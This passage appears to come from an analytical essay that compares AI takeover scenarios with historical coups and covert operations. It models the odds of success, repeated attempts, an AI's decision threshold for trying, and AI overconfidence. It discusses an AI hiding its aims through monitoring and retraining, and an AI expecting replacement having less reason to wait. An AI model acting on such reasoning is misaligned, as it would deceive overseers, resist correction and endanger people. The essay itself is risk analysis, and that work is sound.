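Opponents also replan, as Napoleon's enemies did, so a planner's advantage depends on how much faster and better it replans than they do. Even that advantage is limited when the next step is someone else's decision. A better planner in Napoleon's place might have left Moscow weeks earlier and saved more of the army, but could not have made Alexander negotiate.

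## What the record means for scenarios of AI takeover

A planner is more likely to succeed if it can find a route with few irreversible steps and few decisions made by other people. Accounts of AI takeover differ greatly in how many of each they involve, and four from 2025 cover most of the range. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of an AI that plots in secret. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, AI systems take over after companies and the US government have come to rely on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a few people seizing power with AI's help. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and others, describes people losing control without anyone planning it.

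| Scenario | What has to go right | Whose cooperation it needs | Can it recover from a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed plan | Many steps, all kept secret | People who help without knowing the aim | Yes, while nobody has noticed |
| Takeover from positions already granted | A few steps, after people have handed over authority | Officials and companies that choose to rely on AI | Mostly, until people discover the AI's aims |
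| Human-led coup | Enough AI systems obey the plotters | Fewer soldiers and officials than an ordinary coup | Rarely, once it is in the open |
| Gradual loss of control | Nothing, because there is no plan | Nobody's, beyond their everyday choices | There is no attempt that could fail |

### A concealed plan

One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about Sable, an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Sable hides this and gathers resources until people can no longer stop it. The plan works only if it stays secret through many stages, people help without understanding why, and the copies of Sable keep working towards the same goal.

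America's covert attempts to change governments are the closest precedent. They succeeded 39% of the time, and secrecy damaged several of the plans. An AI might keep secrets better than the CIA did, because it could use copies of itself instead of recruiting people. But the United States began with far more money and authority than Sable does, and it needed to replace only one government at a time.

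In *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their story "isn't a prediction", and that even a few plausible-looking choices by the storyteller make any particular path very unlikely. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it.

This is a fair answer to anyone who only multiplies the odds of each event in the story. How much the other paths raise the chance of takeover depends on whether the paths fail for separate reasons. If ten paths each have a 2% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 18%. But if all ten require the AI to stay hidden for years, and it has only a 5% chance of doing so, the total can't exceed 5%, however many more paths share that requirement.

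Critics also question the assumptions that all the routes share. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables and a fictional story where readers would expect evidence. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that the story depends heavily on a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it at most intellectual tasks, and that the book spends little space defending this assumption.

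The speed of AI progress determines what opposition a takeover attempt would face. After a fast takeoff, one system would face people who had no time to prepare and no AI of similar ability to help them. If progress is slower, many comparable systems would exist by the time any of them could attempt a takeover, and some would be working for the defenders.

James Fodor criticised earlier stories of this kind, by Yudkowsky and others, for skipping the practical difficulties. He first objects that research doesn't speed up simply because more intelligence goes into it. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in scientific progress. New technology also needs factories, materials and long testing. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years from initial design to full production.

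Alexander notes that AI has since solved one of the Millennium Problems, which weakens the first objection for mathematics. But mathematics needs no laboratory, so the point about testing and manufacturing still holds. One reply is that people who know exactly what they are doing can finish a job many times faster than people who are learning as they go. A much more intelligent system would probably need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer. Fodor is right that storytellers tend to assume the answer.

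Fodor also doubts that an AI could manage large numbers of people. Successful leaders have relied on personal presence and a record of achievement, whereas an AI that worked through a human front man would depend on that person's loyalty. An AI that relied on bribes could have its accounts frozen. But many people in history have ruled through others without holding any office. Either way, the AI would depend on the people it worked through, and that kind of dependence ended many of the covert plans in the record.

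### Positions already granted

In *AI 2027*, the AI systems gain power because people give it to them. A leading company uses them to speed up its research, and the US government keeps extending their role because it fears falling behind China. By the time the systems act against people, they already help run the economy and the armed forces.

Elite officers who attempt coups have the same advantage over combat officers, and the Mamluks had it too. Most of the steps that would be hardest for an outsider are decisions that people make for their own reasons, so no one has to include them in a plan.

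Suppose an outsider needs twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and an insider needs only the last five. The outsider succeeds 36% of the time and the insider 77%. If there is only a 30% chance that people give the AI an insider's position without discovering its aims, its overall chance of success as an insider is 23%, lower than the outsider's. But an outsider who fails has usually done something that people can see and punish, while an AI that never gets the position can go on doing its job and may get another chance when people next reconsider how much to rely on it.

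The AI also has to keep its aims hidden through the testing and monitoring that come with a responsible job. It can do this without a detailed plan, just by behaving well, but its goals must survive repeated retraining. It may also need other systems to have compatible goals. Barak's argument that one copy of a model can monitor another is most relevant here, because if people divide authority among many systems that report on one another, no single planner holds it.

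Limiting what AI systems are allowed to do should therefore work better against this scenario than trying to make them worse planners. Such limits are hard to maintain, though, because each decision to give the systems more authority may look sensible by itself, particularly to a government that thinks its rivals are doing the same.

### A coup led by people

An ordinary coup needs some soldiers to take part and most of the others to stand aside. Forethought argues that this need for human cooperation is what protects established democracies, where soldiers stay loyal and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems replaced enough of these people and obeyed one leader, openly or secretly, that leader would have far fewer people to persuade.

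In Singh's theory, plotters win by convincing undecided officers that everyone else will join. A partly automated army has fewer undecided officers. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a coup would not require a fully automated army. It also worries that a few company executives or officials could have sole access to the most capable systems, which could give them a strategic lead nobody else could match.

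Forethought's argument depends less on AI planning than the other scenarios with a plotter do. People supply the long-term goal, and they can give AI many short tasks and check each one. So even if Barak and Edelman are right to doubt AI's long-term planning, that weakness would give little protection against this kind of takeover. The plotters may also start near the top of a government, where their odds of success are best.

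But before the plotters can act, AI has to become much more capable than it was in 2025, and two of Forethought's three risk factors require governments to deploy it in important institutions. Legislators, auditors and suppliers would all have chances to object. A leader who fails to get obedient systems approved can try again the next year, and the first attempt may look like an ordinary procurement dispute. Failure is much harder to survive once a coup is in the open.

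Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. If coup plotters need systems from three suppliers to obey them, and each system has an independent 30% chance of obeying, all three will obey less than 3% of the time. But if all three suppliers have built on the same underlying model, the chance could still be close to 30%, because their systems could share the same weakness.

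This scenario can also turn into one of the others. Forethought points out that plotters might unknowingly rely on AI systems with goals of their own. The coup could succeed, and the systems could later take power from its leaders.

### Losing control without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI gradually does more of this work, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. The changes can reinforce one another, since people with less economic influence may also have less political influence to protect themselves with.

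Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, by one of the paper's coauthors, explains that people could lose control quickly, as in *AI 2027* or the story of Sable, or more slowly in this way. The coauthor thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity loses all power and goes extinct.

We can learn very little about this scenario from coups and covert operations. No one has to keep a secret or carry out a sequence of steps, so compounding does not protect people and may even work against them. Suppose that people keep control only while certain laws and habits last, and that these have a 2% chance each year of breaking down for good. They would have a 67% chance of lasting 20 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50.

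But the process is slow and mostly visible, and nobody is deliberately undoing people's corrections. A country that regrets automating a ministry can hire staff again, at least in the early years. The example's most doubtful assumption is that breakdowns are permanent. If people can usually repair the damage, the odds look much better, as they do for the builders of a late railway.

A gradual loss of control also need not meet the definition of a takeover attempt, because no one is attempting anything. It belongs in the comparison because it could leave people in the same position as a successful takeover. Even if the historical record shows that long plans nearly always fail, that is no reason to dismiss a gradual loss of control, which requires no plan.

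### Is extinction the right test?

In May 2025 RAND published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team first hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered. It then examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that causing extinction would be immensely hard but not impossible.

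The team also identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without people once society had begun to collapse. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

The last two requirements are in tension. An AI that still needs people to run its power supply can't survive without them, but once it has replaced them, it needs much less persuasion. RAND's list therefore implies a long period in which the AI depends on the people it threatens, which is when they have the best chance of stopping it.

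The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had used the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. The group argues that an AI that had gained control could then do whatever it liked in its own time, and that it would not be limited to the three dangers RAND studied.

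The reply is right that control is easier to achieve than extinction, and a takeover requires only control. But the Dutch example makes control look too easy. The 0.01% figure leaves out the German army that had already invaded, and the bombing would hardly have led to surrender without it. Germany also lost the Netherlands within five years because it had powerful enemies elsewhere. A takeover that others could not reverse would have to deal with all such enemies, so its difficulty lies somewhere between forcing one country to surrender and causing extinction.

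One commenter defended RAND by saying it had deliberately chosen a narrow question. That seems fair. RAND's findings are evidence against quick extinction, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could lose control.

### Repeated attempts

All the odds so far have been for a single attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failure puts an end to all further attempts with probability d. Let E be the chance that some attempt eventually succeeds. Either the first attempt works, or it fails without ending the sequence, which leaves the same chance E as before:

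E = q + (1−q)(1−d)E.

Solving for E gives

E = q / (q + (1−q)d).

| Chance that each attempt succeeds (q) | Every failure is final (d = 1) | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

When each attempt has a fixed 10% chance of success (q), cutting the chance that a failure ends the attempts (d) from 50% to 5% raises the chance of eventual success from 18% to 69%. To keep the chance of eventual success below 50%, people would need more than a one in nine chance of ending the attempts after each failure.

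For most coup plotters d is close to 1, because the government knows who they are and can imprison or execute them. It could be much lower for AI, because shutting down one system would not stop another company from training a similar one. For AI, d is therefore the chance that a failure leads people to prevent *all* later attempts, and takeover attempts by many different systems would resemble the many Spanish expeditions more than a single coup.

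The formula probably exaggerates the danger in some ways. It allows unlimited time, and with q at 10% and d at 5% there would be about seven attempts on average. If there were time for only three, the chance of success would be 26%, not 69%. The formula also assumes that defenders learn nothing from a failure that doesn't end the attempts. If they learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the 69% would fall to about 18%.

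The result also depends on why q is 10%. We may not know whether takeover is feasible. Suppose there is an even chance that each attempt has a 20% chance of success and an even chance that none can ever succeed. The average is still 10%, but with d at 5% the chance of eventual success is 42%, because repetition can't help if the task is impossible. However, q could also rise from one attempt to the next, which would make eventual success more likely. That may be the most important omission, since later AI systems would probably be more capable of takeover.

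### Would people notice a failure and act on it?

For a failure to end further attempts, people have to notice it, recognise what caused it and respond strongly enough. If the chances of these are 80%, 50% and 50%, then d, the chance that all three happen, is only 20%. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists properties of an event that would make a response more likely. The event should happen early enough for people to prevent something worse, make a strong impression, and be sudden, because people adjust to a slow series of smaller shocks.

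In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about whether developers will learn from AI failures, which they contrast with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could work out the probable causes of the fire and fix them. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until it misbehaves less often, without finding out exactly what went wrong. That could make the next failure harder to see without making it less likely.

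Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to disagree about what an incident means. If a terrorist used AI to cause a disaster, developers might conclude that the world needs more capable AI for defence. They note that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, even though many people thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. They acknowledge that a shock can also produce a drastic response, as when the United States reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. They conclude that a shock mostly helps people who have already prepared a response.

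That conclusion is convincing, and governments can control how they prepare. Their further claim that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" is weaker, because it assumes that the first systems to attempt a takeover would be capable enough to be almost sure of success. If less capable systems try first, their failures would serve as warnings.

In the story *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on what people decide to do when they find evidence that a company's most advanced system is working against them. The system is the same in both endings, but in one they carry on because of competition with China, and in the other they slow down and regain control.

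Cheating spread less in Vaid's networks of agents when honest agents posted warnings, which is some small-scale evidence that warnings help. But the DeepMind agents that complained about cheating had no way to stop it. Similarly, a government might understand a warning but lack the authority to make companies in other countries stop.

### When would an AI try?

Whether an AI makes an attempt depends on what it stands to gain or lose. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what a rational AI would need before it tried to take over. It has to be able to make plans and stick to them, it has to care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to help, and its incentives have to favour trying. Carlsmith divides the incentives into five factors:

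- how much the AI values its best option other than takeover
- how much it values the world it would have after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the result of a failed attempt

These fit the threshold rule for coup plotters, under which an attempt is worth making when its chance of success exceeds L/(G+L). Suppose an AI values a failed takeover at 0, a successful one at 100, and its best peaceful option at 10. Its gain from success (G) is then 90 and its loss from failure (L) is 10, so it should try if its chance of success is above 10%. If it dislikes deceiving people so much that success is worth only 50, the threshold rises to 20%. If success is again worth 100 but the AI expects its developers to replace it soon, so that its peaceful option is worth only 3, the threshold falls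 to 3%.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk hardly needs to consider such trade-offs, because it assumes that some AI systems could take over very easily and by many routes. If success is nearly certain, even a slight preference for power is enough to motivate a takeover, and the AI can always find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. If success is doubtful, we have to ask how much the AI would gain and how bad failure would be for it.

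The historical record mostly gives reason to doubt that assumption, at least for systems not enormously more capable than people. Such systems might still attempt a takeover. For example, an AI that would act on any chance of success above 10%, and that judged its chances correctly, would act on a 12% chance and then fail 88% of the time. Unreliable plans may therefore lead to failed attempts rather than none, and failed attempts could still do great harm.

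Commenters on Carlsmith's essay disagreed about where the threshold would be. One argued that an AI could get much of what it wanted by lawful means, such as earning money and trading, while a violent takeover would bring heavy losses and might end with the AI shut down. In the example, an AI that valued its peaceful option at 60 would need a 60% chance of success to attempt a takeover. Another commenter expected AI systems to share so few of people's values that a peaceful future would be worth almost nothing to them, which would put the threshold near zero.

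Carlsmith notes that people can try to make the peaceful option more attractive to an AI. A comfortable job does the same for a defence minister. But the offer works only if the AI believes that people will keep their side of the bargain, and a system that expects to be retrained or deleted may have little reason to wait.

### When an AI misjudges its chances

Carlsmith assumes that the AI estimates its own chances fairly accurately, but present systems often misjudge themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several of the most advanced became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models' decisions about what to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high.

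Later results are similar. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model that had just finished a set of tasks estimated its success rate at 77%, when it was 22%. Asking agents to look for faults in the work tended to give the most accurate estimates. In *Blind Spots* (2026), newer models predicted their success before they started and overestimated it by 13 to 41 percentage points, with small models among the worst.

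Developers can probably reduce this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small agent by rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but the study found much less evidence that it could tell which attempts at the same task would fail. A takeover would be harder to judge than any of these tasks, because there are no past outcomes to learn from and people would try to mislead the AI about their defences.

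Overestimates and underestimates also do not cancel out, since only the systems that overestimate their chances go ahead. Suppose twenty different AI systems each have a 5% chance of success and would act if they thought it was above 10%. If they judged correctly, none would try. If each has an independent 10% chance of overestimating enough to act, there is an 88% chance that at least one tries, and each attempt still has a 95% chance of failing. If the systems are copies that all make the same error, there is a 10% chance that all twenty try, and otherwise none do.

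The first attempt would therefore probably come from an unusually overconfident system, and perhaps from one that was not very capable. People could learn from that failure before a more dangerous system tried. But more careful systems would also learn from it what people look for, and people who had stopped a clumsy attempt might wrongly conclude that the problem was under control.

### Choosing a reference class

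Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, so one option is to start with base rates. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for what might happen once AI is better than people at nearly everything. The table gives the average chance of extinction over 50 years that several of these classes imply.

| Reference class | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|
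| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.9% |
| Species that lived through the arrival of a much more intelligent one | 6.7% |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Choices within a class matter almost as much. About 50% of species of very large animals died out soon after people arrived. But the other great apes are also intelligent and, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, caused no such extinctions. Dividing the 50% among the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it among 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The estimate therefore depends on whether AI would affect people as people affected mammoths, or as a newly evolved monkey affected its neighbours.

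Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six, with averages from 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. The estimated share of people's present resources that AI would come to control is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. AI could manage a large part of the economy with people's consent, so this share is not the chance of a hostile takeover. Freitas-Groff offers all these figures as starting points that people should adjust.

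Unlike these classes, the record of coups and covert operations consists of attempts to seize power. It can only suggest how often an attempt would succeed, and the overall risk also depends on how likely an attempt is. If there were a 20% chance that any AI system ever tried to seize power, eventual success rates of 18% and 69% would imply overall risks of about 4% and 14%.

The estimated chance of success again depends heavily on which class of past plots is used for comparison. Coups by elite officers, which most resemble a takeover by AIs from positions they have already been given, succeeded 76% of the time. American covert attempts to overthrow military rivals or break up their alliances, which are closer to the scenario of a concealed plan, succeeded 13% of the time. Both figures are probably too high for an AI takeover, because those plotters only had to gain power in one country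 and did not have to keep it permanently.
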